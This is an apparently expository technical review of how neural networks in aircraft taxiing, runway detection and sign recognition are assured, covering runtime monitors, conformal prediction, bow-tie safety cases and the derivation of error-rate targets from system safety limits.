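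Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same data, which developers normally must not do. They argue that this rule does not apply because the networks only have to reproduce a finite table, not generalise. They also claim that the design meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives, including the one on generalisation, because the error on the complete set of points is zero.

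That claim is reasonable for the networks and the stored table together. The networks alone still get 2.23% of the points wrong in the larger system. A developer who uses the stored table to claim full learning assurance should not also count it as an additional layer of protection under SRM-02, because the table is already needed to correct the known errors and no further protection remains if the check module fails.

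The developer may also not need a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, describes a way to store the tables as a compact graph of yes-or-no decisions. It reports that this saves significant memory without changing any instruction. If the results are the same on certified hardware, the developer could avoid the residual risk of a learned model.

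### Sizing protection to an unknown

In the collision-avoidance systems, the developer can match the protection to the number of errors by storing a larger table for a worse network. This is not possible for camera systems, because no computer could run the network on every possible image.

EASA nevertheless says that protection should be commensurate with the "residual risk/unknown". A developer can calculate how much protection is needed when the risk has been measured. For example, if a network made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the target was once in 10 million, a monitor would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors. But if nobody knows how often the network will meet something unfamiliar, the developer cannot do this calculation. EASA's five considerations can help a developer judge that more protection is advisable, but not how much more.

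A designer can avoid this problem by assuming that the network will produce its worst possible output and making sure the aircraft stays safe when it does. The designer then needs to know how bad an error can be, but not how often it will happen. The Simplex architecture and other forms of runtime assurance are based on this principle.

For the taxiing aircraft, the worst output is probably an empty taxiway when there is an obstacle ahead. Suppose the aircraft also has a simple, conventionally assured sensor that detects any obstacle within 25 metres. The system takes one second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. At speed v, in metres per second, the aircraft needs

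v + v²/4

metres to stop. To stop within 25 metres, it can travel at no more than 8.2 metres per second, or 16 knots. At that speed the aircraft is safe even if the network never detects anything.

With this protection, the system has to taxi more slowly than the intended 30 knots, so a three-kilometre route would take about six minutes instead of just over three. The network can still make the ride smoother by spotting obstacles early, but it no longer makes it faster. The simple sensor also has to meet the whole safety target by itself, because the design assumes that the network contributes nothing to it.

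Better evidence about detection allows a higher speed.

| Distance at which the aircraft can rely on detection | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 16 knots |
| 50 m | 24 knots |
| 80 m | 31 knots |

In practice, "commensurate" means that the developer restricts the operation until the remaining uncertainty can do no harm, without having to quantify that uncertainty. If later evidence shows that the network reliably detects obstacles at 50 metres, the operator can raise the speed limit to 24 knots. But every increase in speed depends on the kind of evidence of reliability that was missing in the first place.

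Some restrictions would remove most of the system's value. The worst output of a landing aid is convincing guidance to the wrong place. If the aircraft cannot check the guidance independently, the safe course is to use the aid only when the pilot can see the runway. That protects against almost any error the network could make, but pilots need the aid least when they can see the runway.

A monitor could allow wider use by withdrawing the guidance only when something seems wrong. It will sometimes withdraw guidance needlessly, which can itself be hazardous. Durand and colleagues' illustrative limit for failing to detect the runway was one in 10,000 approaches. A cautious monitor that wrongly withdrew the guidance on one approach in 100 would cause a similar loss 100 times as often as that limit allows. A less cautious monitor would make fewer needless withdrawals but let more wrong guidance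 through. Whether a designer can keep both within limits depends on how well the monitor can tell bad outputs from good ones.

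## Tests of runtime monitors on aviation neural networks, 2020 to 2026

Two rates describe how well a runtime monitor separates wrong outputs from correct ones. The missed-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Neither rate means much without the other, because a monitor could avoid all missed detections by rejecting every output, or all false alarms by accepting every output. Since 2020, researchers have tested monitors particularly on two aviation tasks, keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline and finding the runway during an approach.

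### Unfamiliar images

Cima and colleagues described out-of-distribution detectors that reduce an image to a few measurements. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses four for runway images: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of visible edges, and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixels are. The developer measures these properties in every training image and marks off the most extreme values of each, such as the outer 1%. In flight, the monitor rejects any image with a value in one of these outer ranges.

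The method assumes that the network's errors occur mainly in unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues warn that unfamiliarity and error are only loosely linked, because networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Familiarity is also hard to define. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers new combinations of familiar features. For example, a training set might include wet runways by day and dry runways at night, but no wet runways at night. A monitor that checks each property separately would accept an image of a wet runway at night, even though the network might not handle it. Valentin suggests holding back some combinations from training and using them as a test.

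A monitor can also check values inside the network. Dario and colleagues record the values in a late layer each time the network correctly detects a runway in a training image. They group these values and define a box that covers each group's range. The monitor rejects any new detection whose values fall outside every box. It checks for signs of an error rather than an odd image, but it assumes that wrong detections produce different internal values from correct ones.

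### Ensembles and stated uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks that a developer trains separately for the same task and runs on the same image. If M networks give the answers y₁ to y_M, with average ȳ, their spread is

s = √(Σ(yₘ − ȳ)² / (M − 1))

If five networks estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline as 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.4 and 1.8 metres, the average is 2.0 metres and the standard deviation is about 0.25 metres. The monitor rejects the answer when the standard deviation exceeds a chosen limit, such as half a metre.

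This works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. Networks that learned from the same images may share a gap and give the same wrong answer. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* compared two runway detectors of different design and found no clear correlation between how accurately they placed the box around the runway in the same image. This is mildly encouraging, but both detectors were accurate most of the time, so the comparison reveals little about serious errors that they might share.

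Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. One alternative, which approximates Bayesian statistics, runs a single network on the image several times, switching off random parts of the network each time. The spread of the answers again serves as the measure of uncertainty, but the repeated runs still take time.

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty in a single pass. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) train a network to give a position and a standard deviation, σ, for each corner of the runway. Training penalises both a large σ and errors that are large compared with σ, so the network does best when σ matches its typical error. The network runs 30 to 60 times a second on a laptop. Running five such networks one after another would cut that to between 6 and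 12. Because a network can give a small σ with a wrong position when an image is unfamiliar, Valentin and colleagues do not rely on σ alone.

### A conformal interval with numbers

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to calculate a margin with a success rate that the developer chooses. In runway detection, the margin is meant to enlarge the network's box enough that it probably contains the whole runway. The numbers below are invented, but the formula comes from *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*.

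The developer sets aside n = 399 labelled images that played no part in training, known as the calibration set. The target success rate is 90%, so the permitted failure rate α is 0.1, and each of the box's four sides gets a quarter of it, or 2.5%. For the left side, the error in each image is

r = x̂ − x

where x̂ is the predicted position of the left edge, in pixels, and x is the true position. A positive error means that the box cuts off part of the runway. The developer sorts the 399 errors from smallest to largest and picks number

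k = ⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉ = 0.975 × 400 = 390

If the 390th error is 12 pixels, the system moves every left edge 12 pixels outwards. With margins of 9 pixels on the right, 6 at the top and 8 at the bottom, a box from 600 to 680 pixels across and 400 to 440 down expands to 588 to 689 across and 394 to 448 down.

The rule works because a new image from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 400 places in the combined ranking, so its error has a 97.5% chance of ranking among the lowest 390. If each of the four sides fails at most 2.5% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 10%. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, but it requires the images in flight to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely.

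A developer can turn a conformal interval into a monitor by adding a limit. If the interval places a taxiing aircraft between 1 metre left and 7 metres right of the centreline, and the limit is 6 metres, the monitor rejects the estimate. The fixed margins in the runway example are less useful for monitoring because they add the same number of pixels to an easy image as to a hard one. Like Schuster and colleagues' enlarged obstacle boxes, they also do nothing if the network draws no box.

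With 399 images, the highest success rate that can be guaranteed is 99%, and the margin on each side is then the largest error in the set. Guaranteeing 99.99% would take 39,999 images.

### Checks against geometry and other sensors

Satellite navigation receivers use a consistency check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. When a receiver has signals from more satellites than it needs, it can test whether all the measurements fit one position. Valentin and colleagues apply the same idea to the four corners of a runway whose dimensions are known.

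1. The network estimates two coordinates for each corner, eight numbers in all, with a σ for each.
2. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation, six numbers in all, that best fit the corners.
3. The software calculates where the corners should appear from that position and subtracts the result from the network's estimates. This leaves a residual rᵢ for each coordinate.
4. It combines the residuals into a single number, in simplified form T = Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ)², and rejects the output if T is too large.

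If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the stated σ, T follows a chi-squared distribution. With eight measurements and six unknowns, the probability that T exceeds a threshold t by chance is e^(−t/2). A developer who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 images would therefore set the threshold at 13.8.

The check cannot detect errors that look like a real change in the aircraft's position. If the network shifts all four corners together, they may almost perfectly match the view from a slightly different position. Valentin and colleagues note that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated. The check would also accept a neighbouring runway with the same proportions.

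A second sensor, such as a satellite receiver, can catch some of these errors. The monitor compares the two position estimates and rejects the camera's if they differ by more than a limit based on their combined uncertainty. If the sensors' errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 metre for the camera and 2 metres for the receiver, the difference has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 metres. A limit of three standard deviations would then allow differences of up to 6.7 metres.

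### Camera-based taxiing

Much of the research on taxiing uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A camera on the right wing photographs the pavement ahead, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Each steering command changes the next image, so errors can cancel out or build up, and tests on separate images cannot show which will happen. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the 24-layer network and two safety requirements: the aircraft must stay on the taxiway and must not turn beyond a set angle.

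*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports a Berkeley team's tests of a version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not initially tell the team which images it had used to train the network. The team varied conditions such as cloud type, let the system steer for 30 seconds at a time and checked whether the aircraft stayed within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Such tests are meant to find failures before an aircraft goes into service.

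Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a monitor for use during taxiing. Their industrial partners supplied a similar system for an unmanned aircraft. The monitor combines the network's two estimates with the aircraft's earlier positions, an outlier detector and a second learned program of 280 decision trees that reads the same image. It then calculates the probability that the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the centreline, and raises an alarm if that probability reaches 30%. The team and its partners chose 30% by engineering judgement, to keep the aircraft from running off the runway or stopping too often.

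The monitor also forecasts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead, roughly the time it would take to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The team tested the monitor on simulated images in several conditions. In the table, a missed violation means the aircraft was outside the limit without an alarm. For the network alone, an alarm means its own estimate exceeded 2 metres.

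| Network's training conditions | Test condition | Missed violations, network alone | Missed violations, monitor | False alarms, network alone | False alarms, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 13% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 15% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
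| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2% |

The last row is the most worrying. A clear late morning is very close to the network's training conditions, so a detector of unfamiliar images would probably accept the pictures. But when the aircraft was too far from the centreline, the network placed it within the limit four times out of five. The monitor corrected most of these errors but missed one in five.

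The zeros in the upper rows call for some caution because the monitor learned from about 37,000 images from the same simulated environments that supplied the networks' training images. It is effectively a second vision system trained on similar images, so its errors at a real airport may not be independent of the first network's. Asaadi and colleagues say their validation is not exhaustive. They turned the monitor's output into commands to stop, slow down or continue, but report no measurements of how those commands affected the aircraft's path.

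Later studies concentrated on the closed loop. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts TaxiNet's estimates into a few positions and models the whole system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. *SAVER* (2024) examines a simulated aircraft that starts 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees and taxis 100 metres with random noise in its camera images. With no monitor intervening, the aircraft's probability of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%.

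Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, added protection to a loop of this kind, using a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. Their network sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and conformal prediction turns its answer into a set of combinations that should include the true one. A filter, called a shield, then permits only steering commands that are acceptable for every combination in the set. If the set contains only "on the centreline" and "slightly left", going straight may be acceptable for both. If it includes both "far left" and "far right", there may be no acceptable command, and the robot is stuck.

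The team calculated results for up to 30 steps, with conformal success rates of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. A higher rate gave larger sets, fewer departures from the taxiway and more stuck robots. At 95%, the protected robot completed its task more often than one whose shield assumed perfect vision, but at the two higher rates it often got stuck and completed the task less often. A taxiing aircraft that gets stuck can usually stop and call for help.

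The calculation may overstate the shield's performance because it draws a new network error at each step according to the robot's position, and so omits lasting errors from causes such as glare. The conformal guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The team photographed the taxiway from random positions, but a robot under the shield's control spends more time in some positions than in others, so the images in operation come from a different distribution. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration images with the shield in place and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

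### Runway detection and position

Recent runway studies mostly use LARD, an open collection of landing images. In the 2025 study of conformal boxes, 73.9% to 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway, against a target of 70%. The boxes exceeded the target partly because the method cautiously divides the permitted failures equally among the four sides. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels a side.

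The study also exposed a weakness in the standard measure for scoring detectors, which rewards overlap. The two original networks scored about 97 and 98 out of 100 on that measure, but only 0.8 and 1.3 when a detection counted only if the box contained the entire runway. Enlarging the boxes raised the scores on this stricter measure to between 53 and 57. The stricter measure matters because the next stage of a landing system cannot locate a runway corner that the box has cut off. About a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway, and the study did not test the system in a closed loop. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies conformal prediction to flight tests, together with a prediction model and nearest-neighbour classification.

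Valentin and colleagues tested their geometric check on 1,261 LARD images, after cropping each one so that it contained the runway. On ordinary outputs, the statistic T closely followed the theoretical curve. The team then altered the network's estimates to put the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, and the values of T were clearly separated from the ordinary ones.

The result is good, but the error was large and rather artificial. Because T depends on the square of the residuals, an error a tenth as large would add roughly a hundredth as much to T, and might not stand out from the ordinary values. The paper gives no missed-detection or false-alarm rates, and the check was not tested in a closed loop.

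The most informative figures come from Dario and colleagues, who compared three monitors on the same network. They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

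One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach the team had designed the network for. The others were the checks on image properties and on the network's internal values. The team reported each result as a share of all images. The results are converted below to missed-detection and false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
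|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, and each caught many that the others missed. But they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Rejecting 39% of images at random would have caught 39% of the errors. An output that passed all three monitors was still wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less often than with no monitor.

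These figures somewhat understate the performance of the position check. The table counts a rejection as a false alarm if the network is right, even when the aircraft is outside the intended approach and should not be using the network. However, the test gave the monitor exact positions, which real instruments would not. The comparison with random rejection is fairer to the check on picture properties.

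That check did far better on images the team had deliberately damaged. The next table gives the results when it was combined with the check on internal values.

| Damage to the image | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 32% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Slight fog | 24% | 52% | 46% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 3% | 95% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 71% | 35% |

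The monitors missed no errors on noisy images because they rejected almost every image, so results from noise alone would make them look perfect. In heavy fog, the network was still right about 71% of the time, but the monitors rejected nearly all of those correct outputs. With medium frosted blur, which might resemble a dirty lens, they missed most of the errors. Artificial damage that changes the whole image is much easier to detect than whatever made the network fail on ordinary images.

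Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind currently make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They think a high rejection rate is acceptable for damaged images because such conditions are relatively rare. Noise may be rare, but fog is common at many airports, and a pilot would most want help finding the runway in fog.

### Averages that hide failures

Like the generalisation bound, an uncertainty estimate can be right on average but badly wrong in particular conditions, such as dusk. Valentin's thesis proposes testing different groups of images separately, but someone must first identify the groups.

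Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since its guarantee is also an average over all images. The guarantee can fail altogether when conditions change. In the worked example, the left margin was 12 pixels, and perhaps 340 of the 399 calibration errors were below 6 pixels. If haze doubled every error, only about 85% of left edges would fall within the margin, instead of 97.5%. If the other sides suffered equally, the guaranteed success rate for the whole box would fall from 90% to 40%. The system would still add the same margins, because it calculated them from clear images.

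A developer could recalibrate with hazy images, but the aircraft would then need a haze monitor to determine which margins to use. Researchers are studying conformal methods that tolerate some change in conditions, though the tolerance has to be specified in advance.

### The cost of false alarms

In a landing system, even a low false-alarm rate per image can produce false alarms on most approaches. At ten images a second, a two-minute approach produces 1,200 images. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 70% of approaches will have at least one. To keep false alarms within Durand and colleagues' limit of one approach in 10,000, the rate per image would have to be about one in 12 million.

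For the geometric check, the threshold would have to rise from 13.8 to 32.6, so residuals would need to be only about one and a half times as large to trigger the alarm. This calculation relies on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, and 1,261 images are too few to check that tail. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's σ was slightly too small and suggested increasing it by about 20%. Without that correction, false alarms at the higher threshold would be about 150 times as frequent as intended.

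The designer can instead have the monitor wait for several rejections in a row before acting. This removes isolated false alarms but not those caused by a lasting condition such as fog, and it delays the response to real errors. An aircraft on approach can travel 60 metres in each second of delay.

False alarms also make real ones less believable. In Dario and colleagues' test, with all three monitors running, about one alarm in four was real. If the network improved until it was wrong on only one image in 1,000, and the monitors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 800 would be real. A crew would have good reason to start ignoring them. None of these experiments measured pilots' trust, so they don't show how soon that would happen. Asaadi and colleagues came closest when they used feedback from their industrial partners to refine a display of the monitor's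 confidence for safety observers.

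## Putting the protective layer into a safety case, 2019 to 2026

A monitor that catches half of a network's errors might make an aircraft much safer or make little difference, depending on how often the network is wrong, what its errors lead to and what happens after an alarm. Engineers bring these facts together in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

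EASA's building blocks supply much of the material for such an argument. However, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) pointed out that neither the agency's roadmap nor its machine-learning guidance explicitly mentioned assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases but also covers properties other than safety. NASA's engineers have used safety cases for real flights. Denney, Pai and Whiteside describe one for a fleet of small drones flying beyond visual line of sight in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*. According to *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach*, the aviation regulator and NASA's review boards examined several such cases and approved the flights.

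### From a hazard to its barriers

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, organise a safety case around bow-tie diagrams. The hazard is in the middle. Lines from its possible causes converge on it from the left, and lines to its possible consequences spread out to the right. Each line has barriers, which are measures meant to stop one event from leading to the next. Denney and Pai call several connected diagrams a safety architecture.

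Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, draw a bow-tie diagram for an aircraft that taxis by itself at 25 knots on a wet runway, at dusk and in low visibility. The hazard is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. The two causes shown are a controller that steers when it should not and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. Four barriers come before the hazard (runtime monitoring, a switch to another controller, redundancy, and a switch away from the learned perception), and emergency braking comes after it.

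The argument follows the diagram from right to left. Overruns are rare enough because the hazard is rare and the brakes usually work. The hazard is rare because its causes are uncommon and the earlier barriers usually stop them. The main claims for a network with a monitor and a backup might look like this:

| Part of the case | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The aircraft runs off the side at most once in a million taxi operations | The claims below, combined in a risk calculation |
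| Hazard and causes | Engineers have found the ways of straying, and each is as rare as stated | Hazard analysis, weather and runway records |
| Model | The network estimates position well enough in the stated conditions | Learning assurance, test results |
| Monitor | It detects enough of the dangerous errors, in time | Tests on known errors, timing measurements |
| Backup | It keeps the aircraft on the runway after taking over | Conventional verification, braking tests |
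| Independence | No single fault defeats several protections at once | Analysis of shared parts, joint tests |

The evidence can be of several kinds. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues list the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources. *Safe AI* (2022) sketches a safety case for landing a spacecraft on an asteroid. The case combines conventional verification of the planning software, evidence about the neural networks, and runtime monitoring.

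Whatever the evidence, the top claim depends on the barriers working as well as stated and the causes being as rare as stated. Most of the difficulty with machine learning is in establishing those two conditions.

### The model's part of the case

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, produces the part of the safety case that concerns the learned component. It has six stages:

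1. decide which system safety requirements apply to the component;
2. turn them into requirements that a model can meet;
3. collect and check the data;
4. train the model;
5. verify it;
6. integrate it with the rest of the system.

Each stage ends with a piece of written argument, which the developer produces by filling in an AMLAS template. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

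The second stage turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the machine-learning model. In one of the York examples, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. For the model, this means that each box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A developer can test the requirement for the model on a set of images, but not the original requirement for the car.

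The developer accounts for a protective layer earlier, in the first stage. If a conventional component provides redundancy, the safety requirements for the learned component should reflect that and may be less demanding. The same applies if a human supervises the system, though the developer must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much. Fenn and colleagues add that under current aviation practice a developer can take credit for such protection only once. If a monitor has already justified a lower assurance level for the whole function, the developer cannot use it to justify a further reduction for the network inside that function.

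AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that someone else has allocated the system's safety requirements correctly. This division of labour is sensible, but it can leave a gap. The case for the network may rely on a monitor that catches 999 errors in 1,000, while the case for the monitor relies on a network that rarely errs. Each case can be sound without addressing whether a single event could make both the network and the monitor fail, so the safety case for the whole system should address it.

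### What failure-free hours can show

Testing seems the most direct way to support the top claim. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a developer can therefore claim a failure rate below about 3 per 1,000 hours. The same formula gives the earlier figures for service experience with 100 aircraft. The table gives the times for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, and also includes the strictest limit.

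| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3.0/n to 4.7/n. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a function meets the limit for catastrophic failures, and it can barely show that it meets the limit for hazardous ones.

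### Multiplying errors by misses

A protective layer offers a way round this, because the developer can test the network and the monitor separately. An error reaches the aircraft only if the network makes it and the monitor misses it, so

rate of undetected errors = λ × m

where λ is now the network's rate of dangerous errors and m is the probability that the monitor misses an error, given that the network has made one. In the earlier example, one dangerous error in 10,000 hours and a monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 of them give one undetected error in 10 million hours. A backup that failed on 1 in 10,000 takeovers would raise the total by only a tenth.

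The saving in test time is large. Showing 1 in 10 million directly takes 30 million hours. Showing the two parts takes 30,000 failure-free hours for the network and 3,000 errors, all caught, for the monitor. (Two 95% limits multiplied together give at least 90% confidence in the product.)

The value of m must come from the errors the network actually makes. If the monitor misses half of them, as the best combination did in Dario and colleagues' runway test, the protective layer only halves the rate. The value of λ is also uncertain. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineers had no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rate of a machine-learning component.

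Suppose, however, that both figures are right for most errors, but the monitor looks through the same camera as the network. Moisture on the lens causes 1% of the network's dangerous errors, and it blinds the monitor too, so the monitor misses every one of these. Writing c for the share of errors with a shared cause, the rate becomes

λ × (c + (1 − c) × m)

| Share of other errors the monitor misses | Undetected errors in 10 million hours, no shared fault | With the shared camera fault |
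|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

The shared fault leaves at least 10 errors undetected, however good the monitor is at everything else. To get the number back below 1, the designer has to make the shared cause rarer, for example by giving the monitor its own sensor. A second camera would deal with moisture on one lens but not with fog, which affects both.

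EASA may ask the developer to show that the protection is sufficiently independent, which is hard. To support a limit of 1 in 10 million, the developer must show that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the network's errors share a cause with a miss by the monitor. That again takes about 3,000 errors. At one error in 10,000 hours, the network would take 30 million hours to produce them naturally, exactly as long as testing the whole system directly. The developer can generate errors much faster in a simulator, but a simulator reproduces only the shared faults that somebody thought to put into it.

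In practice, developers partly demonstrate independence and partly assume it. They can find shared parts by inspecting the wiring, power supply and sensors, but this inspection cannot reveal that two networks trained on similar pictures miss the same things. NASA's risk model had a related limitation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) lists dependencies between barriers among the extensions still to be made.

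### From a system target to a model target

The calculation so far starts with an error rate and works out what it means for the aircraft, but a designer needs to start with what the aircraft can tolerate and work out how good the model must be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, found that earlier research gave examples of model requirements but said little about where the numbers should come from. The paper derives them for one case, an aircraft emergency-braking system adapted from work by Dmitriev and colleagues in 2024.

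A forward-facing camera looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. A neural network examines each image, and conventional software uses twelve images to decide whether a sign is there. If so, the system alerts the crew. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. The pilot is still the main protection against entering a closed area. The alert system, which includes the learned model, is an additional protective layer for when the pilot is distracted.

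Because the pilot remains responsible, a missing alert counts as a Minor failure. US guidance for small aeroplanes allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment divides this allowance among the parts of the system and allots the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes two signs per flight and so halves the figure to 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

The next step is to choose how many of the twelve images must show the sign before the software believes it. Pai chooses six, so the system misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more images. If m is now the chance that the network misses the sign in one image, and the images are independent, then

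P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways of choosing i images out of twelve. The result equals the target when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000. For comparison, Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. On Pai's formula, that would give about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target.

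The developer has to estimate the network's true miss rate from test images. Pai allows the estimate to differ from the true rate by up to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent images.

The method lets developers justify a number they might otherwise have picked by convention. An engineer can trace the 0.1 back to the severity of a missing alert and dispute any step. But the derivation also shows how much the result depends on the independence assumption. The first results column below uses Pai's formula. The second adds an invented condition in which one sign in 1,000 is in low sun and the network misses it in 70% of images.

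| Misses per image in normal light | Missed signs, independent images | Missed signs, with occasional glare |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 20% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 210 |

If images were independent, a network that missed 2% of them would come close to aviation's strictest target. The glare column shows why that result is too good to believe. As with the shared camera fault, a rare condition that affects several images together limits how low the failure rate can go, here to more than four times the permitted rate. The network would still pass the image test. Among 26,393 random images, about 26 would show a sign in glare, and the 18 or so extra misses would be too few to notice among more than 2,600 ordinary misses.

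Pai acknowledges that successive camera images are not independent. He says the formula is only for setting the requirements, and that the developer must verify the finished system with realistic image sequences. He also argues that random misses fall between the best case, where the network always finds the sign, and the worst, where it always misses it. He concludes that the requirements are the minimum necessary.

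The first reply is fair, but it shifts most of the work to verification. A network can meet the requirement for single images while the system fails the requirement for taxi operations, so the developer has to test the taxi requirement directly. By the rule of three, that takes about 15,000 independent sign encounters with no misses. The 26,393 images would make up only about 2,200 sequences of twelve.

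The derivation also assumes that the camera works and stays in calibration, that no data are lost or corrupted between components, that image preparation adds nothing misleading, and that no other object looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai considers only missed signs and says that the requirements are too optimistic until the method also covers false detections. He leaves robustness to unusual or disturbed images for later work.

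### Unforeseen inputs and new conditions

Behind Pai's miss rate is a definition of failure probability that applies to any fixed model. List every possible input, mark the ones the model gets wrong, and add up how often those inputs occur:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

The definition includes inputs that nobody foresaw, although their P(x) is unknown. Pai treats failures on these inputs as a sign that the developer has described the operational design domain inadequately, following the way conventional software standards treat a lack of robustness. Engineers then know where to look for the mistake, but not how likely it is.

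Operating experience can support a slightly stronger claim, because a fleet's failure-free hours include any unforeseen inputs it met. After n failure-free hours, the operator can claim a failure probability for unforeseen inputs as a group, but only down to 3/n, and only if someone would have noticed the failures. A claim of one in a billion has to rest on something else, such as a backup that keeps the aircraft safe whatever the network does.

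The claim also covers only the mix of conditions in which the fleet flew. Suppose a network has 30,000 failure-free hours, of which 1% were at night. The limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 hours overall, but the 300 night hours support a limit of only 1 in 100. If the operator switches to night flights, the second limit applies, even though the aircraft and its software are the same.

Pai's example is sensitive in the same way. If haze doubled the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the system would miss signs 78 times as often. As in the earlier taxiing example, a wet surface could also make the system fail without changing the network's performance. Stopping from 30 knots normally takes 66 metres, including reaction time. If the surface halved the braking, it would take 86 metres, but the sign is visible at only 85.

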